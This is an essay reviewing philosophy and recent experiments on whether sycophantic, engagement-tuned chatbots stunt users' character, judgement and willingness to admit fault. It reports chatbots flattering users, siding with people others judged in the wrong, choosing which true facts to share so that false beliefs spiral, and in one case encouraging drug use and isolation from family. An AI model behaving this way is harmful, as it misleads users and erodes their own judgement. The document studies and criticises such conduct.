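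Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, thought that people tend to grow of their own accord when someone treats them in the right way. In 1957 he wrote that a therapist should offer genuineness, accurate empathy, and "unconditional positive regard", meaning acceptance that doesn't depend on how the client behaves. He expected clients treated this way to become less defensive, more open to their feelings, and readier to trust their own judgement.

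Rogers was wary of praise, though he may seem to favour the warm chatbot. In *On Becoming a Person* (1961), he warned that a positive judgment can be as threatening in the long run as a negative one, because telling people they are good implies a right to tell them they are bad. A therapist in his style would accept Dana while she was furious without telling her that she had been right to send the message.

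In self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose that people have three needs, which are autonomy (acting for reasons they endorse), competence (meeting challenges effectively) and relatedness (caring for others and being cared for). They predict that people who can meet these needs will gradually internalize values that began as outside pressure.

### Where the accounts conflict

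Apart from Frankfurt, who says little about how people change, these writers all think people grow through their own activity. A parent or therapist can help but can't do it for them. None of these writers measures success by a person's satisfaction at the moment.

These thinkers disagree about who sets the standard for growth. Aristotle and Callard think some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, so a person can be wrong about whether he is growing. Frankfurt looks to the person's own second-order volitions, meaning which desires he wants to act on, and Rogers trusts each person's sense of direction. Mill wants people to choose their own plan of life, but he also holds that it is better to be Pericles, the Athenian statesman, than John Knox, the Scottish Calvinist reformer.

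Aristotle and Mill also disagree about guidance. Aristotle approves of lawmakers forming citizens' habits, while Mill fears that people who merely conform end up with no character of their own. Both would insist that Dana do the apologising herself, but a follower of Aristotle might let a chatbot coach her through many apologies until she made them readily, while a follower of Mill would want her to work out each one on her own.

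### Friends, flatterers and chatbots

Aristotle thought that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. In *On Friendship, Bk. VIII of the Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character. People who are friends for use or pleasure value what they get from each other, and they part when it stops. Friends of good character wish each other well for the other's own sake, and both know it. Such friendships are rare and take time, since people can't know each other until they have "eaten salt together". Aristotle also thought that most people love flattery because they would rather be loved than love. A flatterer is, or pretends to be, a friend of lower standing who seems to love more than he is loved, which is also a fair description of a sycophantic chatbot.

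Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, applies Aristotle's distinctions to chatbots. He argues that they can be useful and pleasant but can't care about anyone's wellbeing, and that better programming would only help them imitate care. If he is right, a chatbot can't be a friend in Aristotle's full sense. But it could still help someone grow without caring about them, as a book can. It is therefore better to ask, for each contribution a conversation partner makes, whether an AI could make it too.

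Conversation partners contribute to growth partly by example, because people pick up habits and standards from those they spend time with. A chatbot can set a good example of some things, such as putting the other side of a dispute fairly. It is a worse example of virtues that involve overcoming something. A nurse who is patient at the end of a double shift shows how much effort patience can take, which a chatbot can't show because it never gets tired. A sycophantic chatbot also sets a bad example of admitting mistakes, because it apologises as soon as the user objects, whether or not it was wrong.

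Correction is easier for an AI to supply. Dana's chatbot found the line she had entered twice, and it could also point out that this is her third sharp message in a month. It might do better than her sister, who forgets things and wants to avoid an argument at the weekend. But the chatbot knows only what Dana tells it, while her sister has watched her lose her temper. Her sister also risks an argument by speaking up, so Dana can tell that the matter is serious. With the chatbot, Dana can reword her question until it stops objecting.

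A friend can also resist Dana, either by telling her that she is wrong or by refusing to go along with her. Her old friend's silence is resistance of the second kind, and Dana can't press a button to get a different response. Machines can supply opposition too, and chess players have improved for decades by playing against computers. But those players seek out opposition, while Dana, late in the evening, wants an ally and can always switch to a rival product. A designer could still build in mild resistance, for instance by having the chatbot ask for Dana's own draft before it offers one.

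Friends also have needs of their own. They fall ill, move house and ring at bad times, and people learn to look after others largely by doing it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops a theory of this kind of learning in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts from factory automation, which made skills that machinists had built over years less valuable. Moral skills, such as noticing that someone is ashamed or staying with a person in pain, also come from repeated practice. If a technology removes chances to practise, people may lose these skills or never acquire them, and they can't become virtuous without such skills. Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She also argues that technology could create new chances for moral practice.

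Vallor explains how the damage could happen, but not how much of it there is, which depends on what the AI replaces. Dana loses a good deal of practice if she spends an hour with the chatbot instead of listening to her sister's troubles, but none if she would otherwise have watched television.

Current chatbots have no needs, as far as anyone can tell, but companion apps imitate having them. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, some users reassured a companion that acted clingy. This may be a kind of practice in kindness, just as a child who feeds a digital pet practises remembering. But those companions were only prompting users to keep talking, and a user who leaves one does not let anyone down.

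Other people also give us a picture of ourselves. *Magna Moralia*, a treatise attributed to Aristotle, points out that people blame others for things they do themselves without noticing, and it compares a friend to a mirror in which we can come to know ourselves. Kim (2021), in *Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics ix 9 on Why the Happy Person Needs Friends*, finds in that chapter the similar thought that even a happy person needs friends for a kind of self-contemplation she can't manage alone. Kim acknowledges that most commentators read the chapter differently. In *The Intercepted Self* (2025), relationships matter still more, because a person's preferences and interests arise through dealings with other people, surroundings and technology. On that view, a chatbot someone talks to daily would help form that person as well as reflect them.

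The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger examines what AI companions do to people's self-image in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026). *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* explains that people may come to think they are funny because others laugh at their jokes, and that an AI companion can influence them in the same way. Leuenberger sees benefits in conversations with AI companions, which can prompt reflection as a diary does because they are entirely about the user. People can admit embarrassing things, notice inconsistencies in what they say, and try out sides of themselves that they would hide from others.

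Leuenberger also thinks a companion can distort a user's picture of himself. It rarely reacts to cruelty with anger or rejection, so a cruel user may never realise that he is cruel. It can't watch what he does or ask anyone else about him, which makes it poor at correcting self-deception. And the company can change the companion whenever it likes, as Replika's users found when updates altered its personality. Leuenberger infers these effects from how the products work and doesn't measure them. The main benefit and the main risk plausibly both come from the absence of another person to judge the user, which makes it easier for him to confess but also to avoid being found out.

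### Five capacities to look for

Growth in general is hard to study, but these accounts point to five capacities that researchers can look for one at a time.

| Capacity | Why growth depends on it | What it might look like in Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Owning one's faults | Someone who can't admit that she acted badly has no reason to practise acting better. | She tells her friend, without prompting, that the message was unfair. |
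| Judging for oneself | Mill's faculties develop only when a person weighs reasons and chooses. | She can explain why she took the chatbot's advice or ignored it. |
| Sustaining effort | Habits take repetition, and Callard's aspirants must persist before they enjoy what they are learning. | She stays with a hard problem when an easy answer is a click away. |
| Bearing friction with others | People acquire Vallor's moral skills by dealing with others who resist them or need something. | She keeps talking to a friend who is angry with her. |
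| Knowing oneself | A person can't choose among her desires, as Frankfurt describes, if she doesn't know which ones move her. | Her account of her part in the quarrel is one her friend would recognise. |

A person can gain in one capacity while losing another. Talking with a chatbot might teach Dana a lot about her own motives but leave her less willing to sit through a friend's complaints. The five capacities also don't cover all of good character, because they leave out kindness and justice. A patient, self-aware swindler might have several of them. But people who lack the five will find it hard to become kinder or fairer.

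### Is growth too contested to guide anything?

People disagree deeply about what a good person is, most sharply over self-sacrifice, piety and ambition. A critic could therefore argue that growth has no agreed meaning and that anyone who uses it as a standard is imposing private values.

Suppose a woman gives up a promising career to nurse her father for ten years. Someone who shares Humboldt's ideal may regret the powers she never developed, though Mill, who shared it, thought that restraint for the sake of others develops the social side of a person's nature. In *Magna Moralia*, a good man who gives up useful things to a friend keeps what is noble for himself. Many Christians would call her choice the best thing she ever did and see no need to ask what she gained. Deci and Ryan would ask whether she did it willingly.

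The accounts disagree more sharply about piety. Mill describes Calvinism as teaching that all the good people are capable of lies in obedience, and he thinks it produces "cramped and dwarfed" human beings. A Calvinist would reject that description, but might well put submission to God above the development of her own powers. The accounts also disagree about ambition. Mill admires strong desires and energetic characters, while many religious traditions treat the wish for greatness as a temptation.

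These disputes, however, are mostly about what the five capacities are for, and much less about whether people need them. A devout Calvinist, for example, examines her conscience, admits her sins, perseveres and puts up with difficult neighbours. The daughter nursing her father will need patience with him and an honest view of her own resentment. Judging for oneself is the least widely valued of the five, because some traditions teach people to defer to scripture or their elders on matters that Mill would leave to the individual. These accounts also come from Western philosophy and American psychology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across many cultures would be.

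The shared core is therefore a usable but limited standard. By this standard, a chatbot harms someone if years of using it leave them less able to admit a fault or keep a friend. The standard does not justify a chatbot in pressing the daughter to put her career first, because that would take a side in a dispute the standard does not settle. The chatbot could still ask whether she has told her brother that she needs help.

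## How worry about growth differs from worry about truth

A chatbot could pass every test of truth while Dana, who uses it, became less able to run her own life. The worry about growth is therefore different from the worry about truth, though the two overlap a good deal. Much of the public debate is about the more obvious failure, in which a chatbot tells people things that aren't so. A company could fix that by making its chatbot accurate without fully dealing with the worry about growth.

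### The worry about truth

An epistemic concern is a worry about whether people's beliefs are true, justified and well calibrated. The clearest cases involve false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

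Most damage to people's beliefs is less dramatic. A person is well calibrated when her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about nine in ten of the things she is 90% sure of are true. If Dana suspects that her friend cancelled out of indifference and the chatbot agrees, she may become certain without having learned anything. She may also stop inquiring because she thinks she already has the explanation.

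*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both effects. It adapted a classic puzzle in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and must work out the rule. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident. In the original puzzle, the rule is that the numbers go up, and people who test only examples that fit their guess never discover this. The 557 participants in the new version worked with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. An ordinary language model held back discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. When the examples were an unbiased sample, people found the rule five times as often.

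Worry about truth has the advantage of needing very little moral theory. Someone who thinks Aristotle and Mill were both wrong about the good life will still want to know whether a friend cancelled plans because the friend's mother was in hospital.

### A truthful companion and an untruthful mentor

Suppose Dana switches to a companion that never misleads her. It says only true things, is open about how sure it is, and leaves out nothing relevant to her questions. Its maker has still tuned it to encourage return visits.

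The companion can choose which true things to bring up. On the evening Dana is almost ready to ring her friend, it mentions that the planning decision on her biggest project has come out, and she is glad to know. It compliments her, always accurately, on her wit and on how she handled a difficult builder. It is available at any hour, so asking for help with a decision or an apology is always easier than doing without it. In ten years, she has not settled a hard question or apologised on her own. She has no false beliefs about this. If she asks whether she could manage alone, the companion tells her that she probably couldn't, and she believes it.

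In another invented case, Amir mentors Leila, who is 19 and wants to qualify as a structural engineer. She did badly in maths at school, and he privately puts her chances at one in five, but he tells her they are about even. Because she believes him, she works for three years. She learns to stay with a problem for a whole evening, and to hear that her answer is wrong without giving up. Then she fails the final exam. Her effort may have raised her chances to one in three, but what Amir told her was never true. Still, she takes abilities into her next job that she wouldn't have developed if she had heard the real figure and decided not to try.

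Amir arguably wronged her. He might have had the same effect honestly, by telling her that most people in her position fail and that he would like her to try. The case is a poor argument for lying to pupils, but it shows that someone can grow because of a false belief. A chatbot that inflated everyone's chances would be far worse than one mentor who did it once, because the true odds would give many of its users a good reason to do something else.

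| | The person grows | The person's growth is stunted |
|---|---|---|
| **What she hears is true** | A chatbot points out that this is Dana's third sharp message in a month. She rings her friend and apologises. | The truthful companion helps Dana with every decision and apology until she can't manage one alone. |
| **What she hears is false** | Amir overstates Leila's chances, and she learns to work at something hard. | A chatbot assures Dana that her friend never cared about her. She drops the friend and never considers her own part in the quarrel. |

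In ordinary life, truth and growth probably go together more often than not, so people rarely have to ask which one they are worried about.

### Is the worry about growth really about truth after all?

A critic can object that the companion did mislead Dana, because a speaker can deceive by choosing which truths to tell. Chandra and colleagues show how well this works. In their mathematical model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot gets two relevant facts and passes one on. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

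In this example, a chatbot chooses between two facts each time it replies. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so 40% of what the user hears points the wrong way. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts always picks the one that best supports the opinion she has just voiced. When that opinion is false, the chatbot can support it unless both facts point towards the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She therefore hears support for the false claim 64% of the time. Each supporting fact multiplies the odds she gives that claim by 1.5, so hearing twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones takes her from even odds to more than 99% confidence. As her confidence grows, she voices the false claim more often and gets more support for it.

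Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals rarer, but even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them. For warned users, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts did more damage than one that made facts up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias. The simulated users were ideal reasoners, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens to real people, but the results show that careful reasoning is not a full defence.

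So the critic is right about many chatbots that never state a falsehood, and checking statements one by one is a poor test even of whether a chatbot leaves people with true beliefs. But Dana's companion is different. It chooses what to talk about but doesn't slant the evidence on any question she raises. The critic might reply that she still knows too little about her friendship, since the conversation keeps moving elsewhere. But even if the companion gave her a full and fair account of the friendship every Sunday, and she knew exactly what she owed her friend, she would still wait for it to draft the message.

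The critic's better argument is that self-knowledge is knowledge. A person who learns that she is quick to take offence has both gained a true belief and grown. Iris Murdoch, the British novelist and philosopher, took this idea much further. *Moral Fog and the Appreciation of Value* (Cocking and van den Hoven, 2022) opens with a passage in which she describes people as anxious animals whose self-absorbed minds spin a veil that partly hides the world. She connects virtue with anything that moves the mind towards "unselfishness, objectivity and realism". On this view, if Dana had really seen how worn out her friend was by hospital visits that evening, she might never have wanted to send a sharp message.

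Murdoch was surely right that much bad behaviour begins with not noticing, but people also behave badly when they see the situation clearly. Someone can be certain he owes an apology and still put it off for a week, which philosophers call weakness of will. Courage also takes more than knowledge. A junior engineer may know that a beam is too thin and that his boss will be furious to hear it. He has all the facts he needs, and learning more about his boss's temper won't help him speak up.

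Accurate beliefs about other people also don't make someone care about them. A bully can know what his victim feels and use it to hurt her. A follower of Murdoch would answer that the bully doesn't truly see her. That may be so, but seeing truly in this sense includes caring about what one sees, which no test of a chatbot's accuracy measures.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), the philosopher Robert Howell reached a similar conclusion about moral beliefs. He imagined an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. A man called Gary doesn't trust his own judgement, so he looks up every moral question and does what the app recommends. Howell accepts that Gary can know right from wrong this way, and that people should sometimes defer to others, as children must and as anyone may have to in an emergency. But he thinks something is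 wrong with Gary that isn't wrong with someone who looks up directions.

Howell thinks part of Gary's trouble is that he doesn't understand why the answers are right, and he uses two more characters to test how much this explains. Urkel can explain and apply any moral theory, but he still lacks something important, because nothing ever strikes him as wrong and he has to ask the app whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula is bad at explaining her reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and has the feelings that the situation calls for. Howell concludes that beliefs taken from the app stay largely cut off from a person's character. A generous person gives, wants to give and is glad to have given, while Gary may have only the correct belief that he ought to give. Dana is in much the same position if she sends a perfect apology because the companion recommended it.

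### Looking for more than false beliefs in real conversations

If people can be harmed without believing anything false, researchers need to look for more than errors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of the chatbot Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. They define values as deep principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

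They illustrate the three parts with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might distort his beliefs by leading him to think the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or he might know what the forest contains but give in, without noticing, to pressure from the AI to put economic needs first, so that his judgement isn't his own. The AI could equally pressure him to oppose the development. Or he might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and have the AI write a public comment that doesn't express his position, so that his action goes against his values. In the last two cases, he can have every fact about the forest right.

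According to the paper, Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud are at the University of Toronto, and Douglas is also at the ACS Research Group. The link to Anthropic gave the team data that outsiders can't get. It is also a reason to check the methods closely, though the results aren't especially flattering to the company.

The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models rather than people read them, to protect users' privacy. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "severe" counts as agreeing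 with "moderate".

Sharma and colleagues refer to "potential" disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did next. They compare the situation to that of a patient whose doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness. There is potential for disempowerment even when the doctor acts entirely in her interest. The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying she regretted following the AI's advice or acting on a false belief it had confirmed. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

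| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The signs of actual harm probably understate the problem, since many people who regret sending a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. Someone whose judgement has slowly drifted may never notice, so finding no actual harm to value judgements is weak evidence that there was none.

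The rates also depend on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. (The figure is nearer 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary.) The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the evenings when Dana talks about her friend.

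In the cases that distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the chatbot usually validated what users already thought and seldom invented anything. In the cases about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the chatbot called their partners toxic or narcissistic and advised them to leave. The cases about actions come closest to Dana's. Some users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, choose the emojis and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. When a reply arrived, they came back for the next line. A few later regretted the messages, and the researchers report the phrase "it wasn't me".

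The users asked for verdicts and scripts, and the chatbot supplied them. Users who were severely distressed, strongly attached to the chatbot, or dependent on it were more likely to have such conversations. The study can't show whether those conditions led to the conversations or the conversations made the conditions worse.

### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. A company that trained its chatbot on raw approval could therefore make such conversations more common.

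Where there were signs of actual harm, however, approval fell well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when they had taken on false beliefs. These ratings are weak evidence that people notice when they have betrayed their values but not when they are mistaken, though that may well be true. The researchers often identified harm to actions and value judgements by looking for regret, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them.

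Anthropic doesn't train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the team also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model's scores to choose among them. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so on this test ordinary training doesn't seem to make the problem worse, but it doesn't correct it either.

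In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Part of the rise followed the release of new versions of Claude, but the researchers can't say what caused it. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study covers only one company's chatbot, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Replika. It is observational, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm. Its most serious limit for the question of character is that the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. One draft message to a friend would probably count as mild potential at most, and ten years of such drafts would look like a series of unremarkable conversations.

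### Why this captures only part of growth

Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave part of growth out of their definition of disempowerment. They define it by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what she is able to do, so losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her or act on her values.

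This is a sensible choice, but it means the truthful companion could score well for years. Each apology it drafts for Dana expresses what she means and repairs a friendship she values. Her loss would count only once she needed to apologise without its help and couldn't, perhaps at a funeral.

The definition also leaves out growth that never happens. A boy of fifteen who has always had a chatbot to write his difficult messages hasn't lost the ability to write them, because he never had it. And the definition measures people against the values they already have. Martin, who gave up the cello and anything else that was hard, may see his situation accurately and live just as he wishes, so by this definition nothing is wrong. Callard's aspirants want better values than their present ones, so living by their present values can't be their whole aim. The researchers are wary of judging values because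 they think each person has to discover her own, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her even when the aim is to help her. Rogers, whom they cite, would have agreed, but Aristotle would have thought the boy needed some guidance.

### Where the worries overlap, and what accuracy tests miss

Some traits matter for both growth and truth. An intellectually honest person looks for evidence against her own view and admits when she finds it. This is part of good character, and it is also how people come to hold true beliefs.

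Sycophancy can damage both a person's grasp of the truth and their growth. If a chatbot tells Dana that her message was fair when it wasn't, she has a false belief and less reason to apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that even one exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Making a chatbot less sycophantic would therefore help with both problems. Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, because users also hand over their judgement of their own accord.

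The two concerns require different tests. A company worried about truth can check its chatbot's statements against reliable references and attach a source to every claim. Dana's companion would pass that check easily. To learn how it had affected her, researchers would have to take it away for a month and see whether she still made up her own mind and rang her friend.

People who disagree about religion, politics and the good life can usually agree on how to check a factual claim, such as whether a budget balances or how many times a friend cancelled. They agree much less about growth, so it is reasonable to demand truthfulness from every chatbot and to be more cautious about demanding that it build character.

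But this advantage shrinks in personal conversations. Among the beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found the chatbot most likely to distort, the most common were about what other people think and feel. Dana can't look up whether her friend still wants to hear from her, but she could find out by calling her, if she can still bring herself to do it.

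## Effects on judgement, responsibility and intellectual effort

Since 2025, several teams have run experiments to test whether chatbots make people less ready to make a call like Dana's. The experiments cover three of the five capacities: owning one's faults, judging for oneself and sustaining effort. The results support premise 3 (that what engages people differs from what helps them grow) if people prefer the replies that do them less good. They support premise 4 (that a person's main conversation partner has a lasting effect on their character) only if the effects last, which few teams have checked.

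Tuning for engagement may not be the cause of a harmful effect. If any helpful chatbot would have the same effect, a company wouldn't reduce the harm by no longer tuning its chatbot for return visits.

### How readily chatbots take the user's side

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether a chatbot would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues thought this overlooked the more serious kind, which they call social sycophancy and define as undue affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies that she did what was right for her.

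They put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They sorted the replies using another language model, whose ratings they had checked against people's. They then calculated the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done.

On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved far more often than people, who approved 39% of the time. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. It chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of a set of plainly dubious actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

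One person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. This matches the average of the gaps on the three sets of queries (48, 51 and 47), so it is probably a difference in percentage points. The human approval rate on the forum posts is zero only because the team selected posts that way. Reddit users also judge harshly, although the team got similar results when it compared the models with paid online workers instead.

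A chatbot that approves of people's behaviour more often than Reddit users do isn't necessarily a worse adviser. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* had experts compare chatbots' advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit, and the experts ranked the chatbots' advice higher for both effectiveness and warmth. But that result doesn't justify the chatbots' siding with half of the people a crowd had judged to be at fault.

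### Owning one's faults

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the person who posted, and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person. They also rated how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The second, with 801 people, was similar, except that the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

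In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. The table shows the difference a sycophantic reply made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
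|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, some told a person wrote the reply, 801 people | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat, 800 people | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects are smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already have firm views about their own quarrels, but they are still substantial for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a disapproving AI reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

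Neither a warm, human tone nor telling people that a machine had written the reply changed these results. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labels and a flatter tone are therefore unlikely to protect anyone. The result also suggests that a friend who always took Dana's side would do her as much harm per conversation, though few friends agree that consistently or are available that often.

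Participants preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, although nobody checked whether participants actually returned.

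One reason for the effect, the researchers suggest, is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. A chatbot could sympathise with Dana for ten messages without asking why her friend keeps cancelling, and she would come away having thought only about herself. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and hasn't been tested separately. Researchers could test it by building a chatbot that takes the user's side but also describes the other person's point of view, and seeing whether users become more willing to apologise.

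### Compared with what?

These experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. If that explained the whole difference, a sycophantic chatbot wouldn't make Dana any more stubborn, though she would miss the benefit of honest criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,099 people, compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones instead. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were just as willing to take that person's perspective. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who led the earlier study, are co-authors.

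This may weaken the earlier result less than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If neutral replies also reassure users, comparing them with sycophantic ones will show little difference even if both do harm. A better comparison would be with people who think about the conflict for ten minutes without a chatbot.

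The experiments also measured people's intentions just after a conversation, not their character. Dana may feel entirely in the right on Tuesday night and still ring her friend on Thursday. To affect her character, the chatbot would have to make her slower to admit fault in general, including in quarrels she never told it about.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing this. In their three-week trial of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot showed no less intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one might be wrong) than users of the neutral one, and rated themselves no more favourably against the average person. Three weeks is short, and a questionnaire is a crude measure of humility, but the result counts against the idea that flattery quickly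 makes people arrogant.

These findings don't depend on why a chatbot is sycophantic, since the researchers instructed theirs to take the user's side. Commercial chatbots may have learned to do this from training on approval, as the GPT-4o update suggests, but they may also have learned it from the polite, supportive writing in their training data. The comparison of 11 models can't separate these causes.

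### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

Judging for oneself means weighing the reasons on both sides, and an agreeable chatbot could discourage this by supplying only the reasons a person likes. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less so. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average. The three-week trial did not find this last effect.

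The experiments separated two parts of sycophancy, finding that one-sided facts made participants' views more extreme while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore keep much of what users like and still present both sides of a political question. Users might not welcome the change, however, because participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

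The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

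The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. But it moved people away from that leaning. After chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) closer together. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than those who had no chat. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result for the ordinary chatbot, 82% expected it to push people apart.

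The researchers think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, a chatbot might give Dana, who is leaning towards a bad investment, three reasons for it that she had already thought of and two reasons against it that she hadn't. The two new reasons may matter more to her decision.

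The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the political experiments found some effects from chatbots that researchers had told to flatter or disagree, but none from ordinary ones. Both sets of results therefore suggest that sycophancy pushes people towards their starting view, but that ordinary chatbots aren't sycophantic enough for this to outweigh everything else they offer. Ordinary chatbots can still do badly on some tasks. In the number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths found that an unmodified chatbot was no better than a sycophantic one.

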